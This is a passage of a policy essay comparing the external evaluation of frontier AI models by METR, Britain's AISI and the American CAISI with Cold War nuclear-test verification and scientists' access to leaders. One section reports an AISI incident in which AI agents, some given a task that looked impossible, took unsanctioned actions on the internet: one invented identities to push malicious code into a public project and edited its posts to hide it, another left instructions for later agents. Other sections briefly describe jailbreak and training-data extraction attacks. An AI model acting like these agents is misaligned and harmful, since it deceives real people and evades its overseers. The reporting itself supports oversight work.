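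In May, METR (2026) had given a similarly divided verdict on an earlier report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too coarse in its questions to provide much evidence about the risk. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

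METR could draw on the public's experience with Opus 4.6 because Anthropic had released it, but outsiders had no such experience with Model 2. Reviewers have the least independent evidence about the newest internal models, where they need it most.

### More access, more redactions

A second METR team had much better access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models for free for the work.

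Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was a combined benchmark score that had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

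An outside statistician would want to see the rest of the evidence before accepting the "about twice" figure, but mostly cannot see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. That is believable, since a description of what speeds up AI research is close to a set of instructions for doing it. It also means that commercial secrecy most restricts access to the evidence about self-improving AI.

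Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. In its public August report, Anthropic said that its research had "not yet" accelerated by a factor of two. Privately, it gave METR a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

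The difference matters to a company that has promised to act at a threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Redactions do not always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which followed a pilot review of four companies, assured readers that, apart from exceptions it noted, no company had withheld anything important to its conclusions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the redactions in Anthropic's report justified on balance. Readers had to trust METR in those cases on whether the gaps were important, but in November 2026 they also had to trust its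 reading of the evidence that filled the most important gaps.

### Can reviewers have authority on evidence that others cannot see?

Haas expects officials to take experts' word on technical matters, so an official who already trusts a reviewer can still rely on a redacted report. But that trust normally depends on other experts being able to find the reviewer's mistakes. A second university could reanalyse an American claim about a Soviet test, but one that doubted METR's figure could not check it, because the relevant part of the report is redacted.

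Cotra, who works at METR, makes much the same argument. Scientists will have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, readers can tell which evaluators are good and which are just friendly to companies, and companies can learn enough about each other's safety methods to copy them. Scientists outside the industry could also join the debate about standards. They have less to gain from fast progress than company staff do, but as much to lose from a catastrophe. Cotra admits that full disclosure is impossible. For example, METR did not publish its prompts or code after investigating the Hugging Face incident.

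Other critics doubt that METR is independent enough to earn trust. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were subject to the rules for financial auditors. Gyges also says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end its access at will. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but banks cannot remove their supervisors.

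The objection about power is stronger than the one about friendship. METR's reviews have been blunt, and Anthropic let them appear when it could have blocked at least one. This is decent evidence that METR's reviewers say what they think, but weaker evidence of what would happen if they found something that endangered a stock-market listing. METR's right to disclose that Anthropic has redacted something helps, because outsiders can then at least learn when a company is hiding a lot.

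Preparing for outside scrutiny can also uncover problems before the review begins. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and reported three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff collecting transcripts for METR in August found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

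On this evidence, METR is more like a cleared adviser such as Bethe than a university seismologist. Officials can reasonably listen to it, as presidents listened to physicists whose calculations the public never saw. But Eisenhower could hear from both Teller and the science advisory committee, who knew the same secrets and disagreed. The METR team did not quite agree among themselves, and Anthropic is also working with other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture. If several teams saw the same material and reported separately, officials could at least learn whether competent people drew the same conclusion from it.

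### What outsiders can still do

Lack of access to frontier systems hinders science in general less than it hinders checks on particular companies. The best models with public weights are only some months behind the best closed ones, and researchers can study their internals without anyone's permission. Some developers publish more than the weights. The Allen Institute for AI also releases the training data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo models, so academics can watch a behaviour appear during training. These models are much smaller than frontier ones, but researchers can use them to start developing many methods for reading activations or detecting deception.

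Researchers can find some flaws in closed systems without privileged access, sometimes because findings on open models carry over directly. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues, most of them at universities, used open models to search automatically for strings of odd-looking text that would make a chatbot obey harmful requests. The same strings worked, to varying degrees, on closed systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Later that year, Milad Nasr and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began to print passages memorised from its training data, and the team recovered more than 10,000 of them with about $200 of queries.

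Academics who study open models can establish that a type of failure exists, and often how it works. But an open model can't show them whether Anthropic's monitoring catches most bad behaviour, or whether OpenAI's next model has a dangerous ability, because those are facts about one company's systems. Waiting some months for open models to catch up also matters more to governments than to science, because officials may have to decide how to respond to a new ability before any open model has it.

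Academics who study a model through a public interface can also lose access when the company withdraws it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model for writing code on which about a hundred academic papers had relied. After protests it kept Codex available through its programme for researchers. Otherwise, academics would have had no way to repeat the experiments in those papers. University seismologists kept their own copies of open data, so no government could cut off their access.

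## Could AI safety institutes do what weapons laboratories did?

A government can hire its own testers if it wants to know more about AI systems than companies will show a professor. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute for this purpose in November 2023, and several other governments have followed. During the Cold War, the American government took much of its technical advice on nuclear testing from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the laboratories that developed its weapons. Their scientists knew the subject better than anyone else in the country, but they had strong reasons to oppose a test ban.

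### What the laboratories contributed

Los Alamos and Livermore designed the nuclear explosives, and Sandia engineered the rest of the weapon. Their staff could therefore tell negotiators how a limit on yield would affect American designs and what Soviet designers could still learn from smaller tests.

The laboratories also built instruments for watching other countries. Los Alamos and Sandia made the detectors for the Vela satellites, which could pick up the X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons from a nuclear explosion in space. The United States launched the first pair in October 1963, days after the Partial Test Ban Treaty came into force.

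Some laboratory staff spent years on treaty work. In 1975, Don Eilers and Don Westervelt of Los Alamos began developing a method for measuring yield, and they were still discussing its use with Soviet negotiators in 1990. C. Paul Robinson, who led the American delegation in the late 1980s, had run the weapons programme at Los Alamos and later became director of Sandia.

The judgement of weapons laboratory experts could restrain officials. When people in Washington accused the Soviet Union of testing above 150 kilotons, Michael May, a senior figure at Livermore, said that classified studies had found no evidence of cheating. DeWitt, a physicist who had worked at Livermore for 26 years, thought the accusation was meant to justify larger American tests (DeWitt 1983). The laboratories might have welcomed larger tests, so May's statement is fairly good evidence that their experts could set aside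 their laboratory's interests when judging a question of fact.

### Opposition to a test ban

The laboratories were less detached about whether the country could accept a test ban. President Carter wanted a comprehensive test ban, and by the summer of 1978 agreement with the Soviet Union seemed close. His energy secretary then brought in Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, and Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, to argue against it. Progress stopped after the meeting. Agnew later said, "We influenced Carter with facts".

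Agnew may have exaggerated his influence. Kincade's *Banning nuclear tests* lists other obstacles, including doubts about whether the Senate would approve a treaty and vigorous lobbying by opponents of military limits. Kincade also notes that the argument had moved from whether the United States could catch Soviet cheating to whether its own weapons would stay reliable without tests. Seismologists could help detect cheating, but only the laboratories had the data to judge whether the weapons would stay reliable.

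Critics thought the laboratories were misusing this position. The Federation of American Scientists replied in 1978 that the laboratories had done little reliability testing in the past and needed little in future. DeWitt pointed to the laboratories' financial interest in testing. Livermore had more than 7,000 employees and a proposed budget of $584 million for 1984, and the general in charge of the weapons programme had told Congress that the programme needed more underground tests. DeWitt wrote that if a treaty banned explosions above one kiloton, the laboratories would be "effectively out of business".

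The case against DeWitt in the same magazine was that weapons designers need tests to keep their judgement sound. A designer who predicts a result and then sees a different one learns how far to trust the calculations. Without tests, the people who vouch for the stockpile would slowly lose the experience that made their assurances trustworthy. This is a serious argument, although it would rule out a test ban forever.

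Congress partly worked around the conflict of interest. Six members asked Batzel to let Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, study the weapons' reliability separately, and the laboratory also produced its own study, *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*. Kidder was much more confident than his employer that the weapons would stay reliable without testing. Both sides had read the secret data, so members of Congress could compare two informed opinions.

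The laboratories softened their position in the 1990s, when the government offered them a large programme of computer simulation and experiments to replace explosive tests. Their directors promised to do their best to maintain the weapons this way, and President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. But the directors could not guarantee that it would work, and in 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 to 48.

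### The Joint Verification Experiment

The laboratories' most useful contribution to arms control came in 1988, when American and Soviet weapons scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The United States had still not ratified the 1974 treaty limiting tests to 150 kilotons, partly because the two governments disagreed about how to check compliance. The Soviet Union preferred seismology, which could be done without visitors near the bomb. The Reagan administration argued that seismic estimates could be wrong by as much as 100%, and wanted to use a Los Alamos method called CORRTEX.

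CORRTEX requires a second hole a few metres from the bomb, with a cable running down it. The blast destroys the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how quickly it gets shorter, which gives the speed of the shock wave in the rock. Scientists who have tested samples of that rock can then calculate the yield, because a larger explosion drives a shock of a given strength farther, roughly twice as far for eight times the yield.

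The method is accurate, but a rival's cable placed close to a bomb might also pick up secrets about its design. President Reagan proposed it at the United Nations in 1984, and experts met in Geneva from 1986. *Side-by-Side as Equals* (Los Alamos Science, 1996) records the participants' memories of what followed. Eilers recalled that for a year and a half the two delegations mostly looked at each other across the table. The talks began to make progress only in September 1987, when the American and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to negotiate in earnest and try both methods on real explosions.

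In January 1988, twenty Americans flew to the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, and a Soviet group visited Nevada later that month. The foreign ministers signed the formal agreement in Moscow on 30 May. By then, Soviet technicians had been working in Nevada for weeks.

The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* describes the arrangements that August, which involved 45 Soviet staff, a 105-page agreement and a bill of about $25 million. An orange plastic fence surrounded the Soviet trailers, and Americans could cross it only by invitation. Signs near the cables to the bomb warned that guards could use deadly force. In July Soviet inspectors had found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock in crates that three Americans had packed at Semipalatinsk, and the three did not go back.

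On 28 June the two sides exchanged rock samples from the test sites and data on five past explosions each, including yields. American officials had never seen official Soviet yields before. Seismologists could use the figures to correct their Semipalatinsk formulas, which had caused much of the argument about cheating.

The United States exploded the first device, Kearsarge, in Nevada on 17 August. John Shaner of Los Alamos had worried that the two sides' measurements and models of the rock would differ too much for them to agree on a yield. But their first results on how shocks travelled through the samples matched closely, and so did the yields they calculated from the explosion a few weeks later. The Soviet Union exploded the second device, Shagan, at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, and the two sides' results agreed similarly well.

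Both governments had technology to promote. On the day of the second test, the White House called CORRTEX "our preferred method" and said the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use, according to the Reagan Library (1988). Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet scientists, brought two oscilloscopes that were faster than any the Americans had and faster than the rules allowed. Eilers thought he wanted to show off Soviet technology.

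The negotiators did not finish the treaty's protocol until 1990. Much of the remaining work was technical, and staff from all three American laboratories helped the Soviet side design devices to stop the measuring cables from picking up secret information. The protocol allowed both seismic and CORRTEX-type measurements, and Soviet scientists later used it to measure American tests, including one of the last, in 1992.

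The experiment also changed relations between the scientists. Mikhailov told Eilers that he had once sat on a committee that chose American cities as targets, and that the work would be harder now that he could put faces to them. In 1990 he invited the American delegation to Arzamas-16, the secret city where Soviet physicists had built their first bomb. Los Alamos and Arzamas-16 signed their first research contracts two years later.

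Each side brought its own instruments and compared its readings with its rival's, so neither had to consider the other's laboratory neutral. But the scientists could do this only because their governments owned the bombs and the test sites, and had decided at the highest level to open the sites.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), is part of the government's science and technology department. It aims to find out what frontier models can do and what risks they pose before the public can use them. In 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, which probably made it the best-resourced body of its kind. It has no regulatory power to demand access to a model or stop a release. Companies give it access by agreement, sometimes before release and with safety filters switched off.

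AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that the best models could complete about half of a set of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. AISI's testers had also found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, though some systems took far more effort than others.

AISI's most striking findings came from an accident in late July 2026, when it was comparing two practice networks on which AI agents try to solve hacking challenges. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran seven models 122 times in total, and agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet across 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

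In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to press one volunteer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The volunteer refused to approve it, and AISI has found no evidence of lasting harm. Another agent left public messages for agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them.

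AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. It had not told them to leave real people alone. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI's security staff noticed the activity only on 28 July, three days after it began, when data started leaving through the anonymity network Tor. They shut everything down within an hour.

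By these figures, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (about 3%). Neither percentage is a reliable general rate, because the agents were working under unusual conditions and the runs were not independent, since some agents used what earlier ones had left behind. AISI also could not tell how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and said it would ask METR to review the incident. A weapons laboratory would be unlikely to publish such an account within about ten days. The disclosure embarrassed AISI and two companies whose cooperation it needs, so it is some evidence that AISI is independent of the companies.

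### The American centre

In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more emphasis on national security and foreign competition. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI (Terrill 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). Most of the events below happened while it was called CAISI.

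The centre makes voluntary agreements with companies and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models. NIST, the standards agency to which it belongs, describes the centre's mandate in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The mandate includes resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. A Chinese official would not consider the centre a neutral scientific body, but the Soviet Union did not consider Los Alamos neutral either.

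By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. In September 2025 the centre published a study of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models in the study. The centre could test DeepSeek's models without permission because anyone can download them.

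The centre has little money for this work. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the centre's 2026 funding is about $15 million and that it would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. The president requested $27 million for 2027. Livermore's proposed budget for 1984 was about 39 times the centre's current funding, even before adjusting for inflation. The centre's teams are small, and all employees must be American citizens. In September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams, none of which was hiring.

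The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, reportedly because of his work there. CyberScoop reported that his successor, Chris Fall, left after three months and that the head of NIST took over as acting director. Eisenhower's advisers had earned their positions largely through weapons work. If experience at a frontier company disqualifies people from the American centre, it will lose many of the people who understand the models best.

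### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes formed in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Germany has also set up an AI Security Institute, according to the legal research group LawAI.

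The network's members run joint tests and publish advice on how to measure models. In its first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined the same Meta model, partly to learn how much differences in method affected the results. This is useful groundwork for shared methods, but the network has no inspectors and cannot require a company to do anything.

China has its own AI safety association but is not a member of the network. The network therefore brings together testers from friendly countries, whereas the experts at Geneva in 1958 came from both sides of the Cold War. Its members could still agree on a testing method and then offer it to Chinese scientists, though the Soviet experience suggests that those scientists would want to help design it.

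### The American rules of 2026

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes how the executive order on advanced AI that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 is supposed to work. Security agencies, together with CAISI, develop a secret benchmark for cyber abilities and use it to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those systems are encouraged to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, so officials can judge whether a model would help attackers more than defenders.

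The order is voluntary. It creates no licensing system and cites no law that would allow one, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. But the Commerce Department already had legal powers over exports. On 12 June it used them to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5, because it feared that adversaries could get round the model's safeguards. Anthropic had to withdraw its two most powerful models for all users until 1 July.

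Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI confirmed that it would initially offer GPT-5.6 only to users the government had vetted. The company accepted the vetting but did not want it to become permanent, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Several analysts concluded that the United States now licensed frontier models in practice. That seems right for these two companies, because a developer that has seen a rival lose its best product for nearly three weeks has good reason to accept restrictions voluntarily.

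Nobody outside the process can check the standard the government applies. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) lists what outsiders still did not know in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with other governments. The last question matters to Britain because American companies make most of the models that AISI wants to test. If the framework restricts sharing, Washington could decide what British testers see.

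Officials also reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out the order. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter to two White House officials about those reports. The centre has since posted work on a Chinese model released in August, so any pause did not stop all of its publishing.

Asia Society calls the wider problem an "expertise-authority gap". CAISI knows most about testing but cannot block a release. The National Security Agency has far more influence and deep knowledge of cyberattacks, but it is less suited to judging a model's general behavior. The Treasury, the White House cyber office and the Energy Department each have a role, but no agency is clearly responsible for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. CAISI and the export-control office belong to the same department, but only the export-control office could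 take Fable 5 off the market.

### Is it better to test than to build?

| Function | Weapons laboratories | AI institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the technology | Designed the weapons they judged | Test models that companies designed |
| Access | Their own work, under government ownership | By agreement, or through public weights |
| Checking a rival | Satellite detectors and yield measurements | Tests of foreign models they can obtain |
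| Treaty talks | Staff on delegations for decades | Little role in talks with China so far |
| Advice on limits | Directors argued their case to presidents | Findings go to officials, who need not act on them |
| Stake in the answer | Jobs and budgets depended partly on testing | No product to sell, but a need for companies' goodwill |

An institute's employees do not lose their jobs if a government limits frontier training, so they could give a president more disinterested advice about such a limit than Agnew and Batzel gave Carter about a test ban. But a company might stop cooperating with an institute after a harsh report, and the institute has few legal means to make it continue.

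Safety institutes also learn less about models because they don't build them. An institute that receives a finished model for a few weeks has not watched it fail during training or seen which fixes worked. The weapons designers' argument about testing applies here too, since people who build models constantly discover that their expectations were wrong. Institutes can get some of this experience by predicting a model's results before they test it, but they will see far fewer surprises than its developers do.

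Builders' knowledge has limits, though. In 1954 Los Alamos designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 and spread fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. AI developers understand their products less well than physicists understood bombs. Anthropic trained Mythos 5 and knew more than AISI about how it was made, but still let its own models break into outside systems during tests, much as AISI did.

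A well-funded institute with full access could probably test whether a model can do something dangerous as well as a company's own testers could. It would be at a greater disadvantage if negotiators asked what the next model might do, or how developers might get round a proposed rule. Weapons laboratories were good at answering such questions because their staff knew how they would get round the rules themselves.

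### The energy laboratories as an alternative

The United States could give more of the work to the nuclear laboratories. They belong to the Energy Department and have supercomputers, secure buildings and thousands of scientists with clearances. Since April 2024, the department's nuclear security agency and its laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers in a top-secret setting. Asia Society describes them as the only part of the government that has run classified evaluations of frontier models on an ongoing basis.

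The weapons laboratories have a clear advantage in judging whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a nuclear bomb. A company cannot easily do this, since it should not have the secret information needed to check. The laboratories and Anthropic have developed a filter that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones, and other companies are learning how it works. Anthropic said the filter was right 96% of the time in early tests.

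The laboratories' advantage shrinks for other risks. Nuclear physicists have no special insight into whether a model would deceive its users, and the laboratories do not train frontier models. They are also becoming customers of the AI companies. Los Alamos arranged in 2025 to run OpenAI's models on one of its supercomputers, and a laboratory that relies on a model for weapons research may not want a treaty that delays the next model.

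American nuclear laboratories might be more natural partners for China on weapons-related risks, since neither Washington nor Beijing wants AI to spread bomb-making knowledge. But their findings would start out secret. Before the 1988 tests, the American and Soviet governments could release figures for their own past explosions because nobody else owned them. An American laboratory that wanted to compare results on a frontier model with Chinese scientists would need permission from both its government and the company that made the model.

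## Do Chinese AI scientists have the access that Soviet academicians had?

An American laboratory that shared test results with Chinese scientists would achieve little unless those scientists could reach China's leaders. During the Cold War, a few Soviet scientists could argue about nuclear testing directly with the country's leader, though he often rejected their arguments. Chinese AI scientists lecture to leaders, sit on ministry committees and help to write standards, but nobody has publicly documented a case of one changing a leader's mind about AI.

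### How Soviet academicians reached leaders

Soviet physicists gained access to the country's leaders by building the bomb. Igor Kurchatov was scientific director of the nuclear weapons programme from 1943 until his death in 1960. Leaders depended on him for weapons, so they more or less had to listen to him on other subjects. Andrei Sakharov, a principal designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, became an academician in 1953, at 32.

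That rank came with a salary for life and some protection. Academicians elected new members by secret ballot, so party officials could not simply appoint them. In 1964 Sakharov spoke against a candidate from a faction of biologists that Khrushchev favoured, and the academicians voted the candidate down. Sakharov lost access to secret work in 1968, and the government exiled him to the closed city of Gorky in 1980, but the Academy never expelled him.

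Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* describes Kurchatov's and Sakharov's attempts to limit nuclear testing. In 1958, at Kurchatov's suggestion, Sakharov wrote an article on the long-term harm from fallout. He estimated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually kill about 10,000 people. Sakharov was sincere, but the article was also useful propaganda for the Soviet government, which had just announced a halt to its own tests and had the article translated for readers abroad.

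The United States and Britain kept testing that summer, so Khrushchev decided to resume. Sakharov persuaded Kurchatov to object, and Kurchatov flew to Khrushchev's holiday residence near Yalta to argue for a delay. Khrushchev refused.

Sakharov tried again himself on 10 July 1961, when Khrushchev told a meeting of weapons scientists that tests would restart in the autumn after a pause of nearly three years. Sakharov passed him a note saying this would favour the United States and endanger the test-ban talks. Khrushchev replied at length over lunch, in front of everyone, that Sakharov should leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov went back to work, and in October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb he had helped to design. Few scientists have had better access to a leader, but it made no difference because Khrushchev had already decided to resume testing.

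Sakharov seemed to have more success in 1962. By his own account, he passed on a colleague's suggestion that the government accept a test ban that exempted underground tests, and he heard that Khrushchev liked it. The 1963 treaty took this form. But Eisenhower had proposed something similar in 1959, so Sakharov may only have revived an idea that Soviet leaders already knew.

Yevgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice-president of the Academy, had a more receptive leader in Mikhail Gorbachev. He accompanied Gorbachev to London in December 1984, three months before Gorbachev took power, and became one of his main scientific advisers. Velikhov also knew many American scientists, partly through arms control committees that the two countries' academies had set up. Those contacts had already influenced a draft treaty on antisatellite weapons that the Soviet Union presented to the United Nations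 in August 1983. The draft drew substantially on a model written by Garwin and another American physicist, Kurt Gottfried.

Evangelista argues from such cases that scientists in a centralised state have few ways to reach the people who decide, but if they persuade the leader, policy can change quickly because nobody else is strong enough to block it. If he is right, a scientist in Beijing would need to convince far fewer people than one in Washington.

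### The 1986 seismic project

The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, arguing in part that nobody could properly verify a ban. At a conference in Copenhagen that October, Velikhov discussed the problem with the American physicist Frank von Hippel.

In May 1986, after a workshop in Moscow, the Soviet Academy signed an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. Each side would put three seismic stations near the other's main test site. The US government was not a party. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Council, recruited university seismologists to do the work. Cochran recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that Velikhov was too busy to run the Soviet side himself, so Mikhail Gokhberg of the Academy's Institute for Physics of the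 Earth ran it.

In July the Americans began installing equipment in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site. A newspaper report from that month, *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*, describes how an international group of scientists then met Gorbachev and urged him to extend the moratorium beyond 6 August. He did extend it.

The stations recorded background noise, earthquakes and chemical explosions, including 10- and 20-ton explosions that the Soviet side set off in 1987 for them to record. Researchers used the recordings to find out how well the region's rock carried the faint, high-frequency waves from small explosions. The agreement required the Americans to switch off their instruments if Soviet nuclear testing resumed, as it did in February 1987, so the stations did not record any Soviet nuclear tests. A Soviet general quoted in the Los Angeles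 Times' *A-Test Not Part of Series and Not Aimed at Perfecting a New Weapon* said the United States had carried out 26 tests during the Soviet moratorium.

The return visit went badly because the State Department, in late 1986, would let the Soviet scientists see the Nevada sites only if they also watched a demonstration of CORRTEX. They refused, since accepting would have looked like endorsing the American method.

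The project's main result was political. A foreign team had set up instruments near a Soviet test site, which made it harder to argue that Moscow would never allow it. Evangelista thinks the project also helped Soviet reformers overcome the military's habit of secrecy. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium* reports that the two governments agreed in September 1987 to start full-scale negotiations on testing. The Joint Verification Experiment followed in 1988. It is hard to say how much of this the project caused, because Gorbachev wanted better relations anyway, though he did have an academician available who knew which Americans to contact.

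### Chinese channels

The highest-level publicly known channel is the study session of the Politburo, the small group of officials at the top of the Chinese Communist Party. The sessions last about two hours, and an academic usually gives most of the lecture. Gao Wen of Peking University lectured on AI in 2018, and Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the second AI lecture in April 2025. According to the official account of the 2025 session, translated by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, Zheng also made suggestions for future work.

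According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, party officials choose the expert and shape the lecture to fit the leader's priorities, with up to three dress rehearsals. One professor said that preparing a 2013 session took over three months. Leaders usually use the sessions to announce their own views and seldom to introduce new policy. This fits the argument of Haas's critics that leaders choose advisers who already agree with them. Still, both AI lecturers had spoken about the technology's dangers, and officials could easily have found professors who hadn't.

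Scientists also advise through ministries. In 2021 a committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology produced ethical norms for AI, which called for keeping AI under human control. Standards bodies offer a more technical route. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, issues its AI safety framework through a standards committee called TC260. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, head of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the committee's group on AI safety. Officials from state bodies serve as vice-chairs.

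Membership of a national academy still brings prestige. Gao and Zheng belong to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. But the Soviet government needed its academicians to build a bomb, whereas companies train most of China's frontier models. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, met Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping soon after the company's success in January 2025. Liang and Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI company Z.ai, have since talked publicly about artificial general intelligence and stressed safety evaluation, according to Tsinghua CISS, a think tank at Tsinghua University.

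Four scientists and policy experts appear most often in discussions of Chinese AI safety.

| Person | Main posts | Documented access |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Heads Tsinghua's College of AI and its institute for theoretical computer science; won the Turing Award | Public letter of praise from Xi in 2024 |
| Xue Lan | Heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | Advises the State Council, China's cabinet; chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms; has lectured at three Politburo sessions |
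| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; directs Beijing's municipal AI safety institute | Sits on a national committee on AI governance; has briefed the UN Security Council |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research; former president of the internet company Baidu | Mostly public advocacy and international reports |

Xue has the best-documented access, but he is a public policy scholar rather than a computer scientist. His most recent Politburo lecture, in 2019, was on emergency management. Yao is the most eminent scientist of the four and perhaps the bluntest. At a conference in Shanghai in 2024, he said of advanced AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xi praised Yao's scientific work in a letter to him that year, but this does not show that Xi shares his fears.

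### The China AI Safety and Development Association

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the fullest account of how these experts gained an official platform. It describes the founders as policy entrepreneurs, people who promote an idea until an institution adopts it.

Chinese experts began signing international warnings about AI in 2023, and China attended the AI Safety Summit in Britain that November. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists favoured creating a Chinese equivalent of the British and American AI safety institutes. In July, Yao and Zhang publicly called for one, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*. The same month, a meeting of the party's Central Committee set the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", without specifying the risks.

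Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and some put up websites claiming the role. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations with a name close to the one China eventually used. The China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, appeared in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who runs the Tsinghua think tank, presented it as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes.

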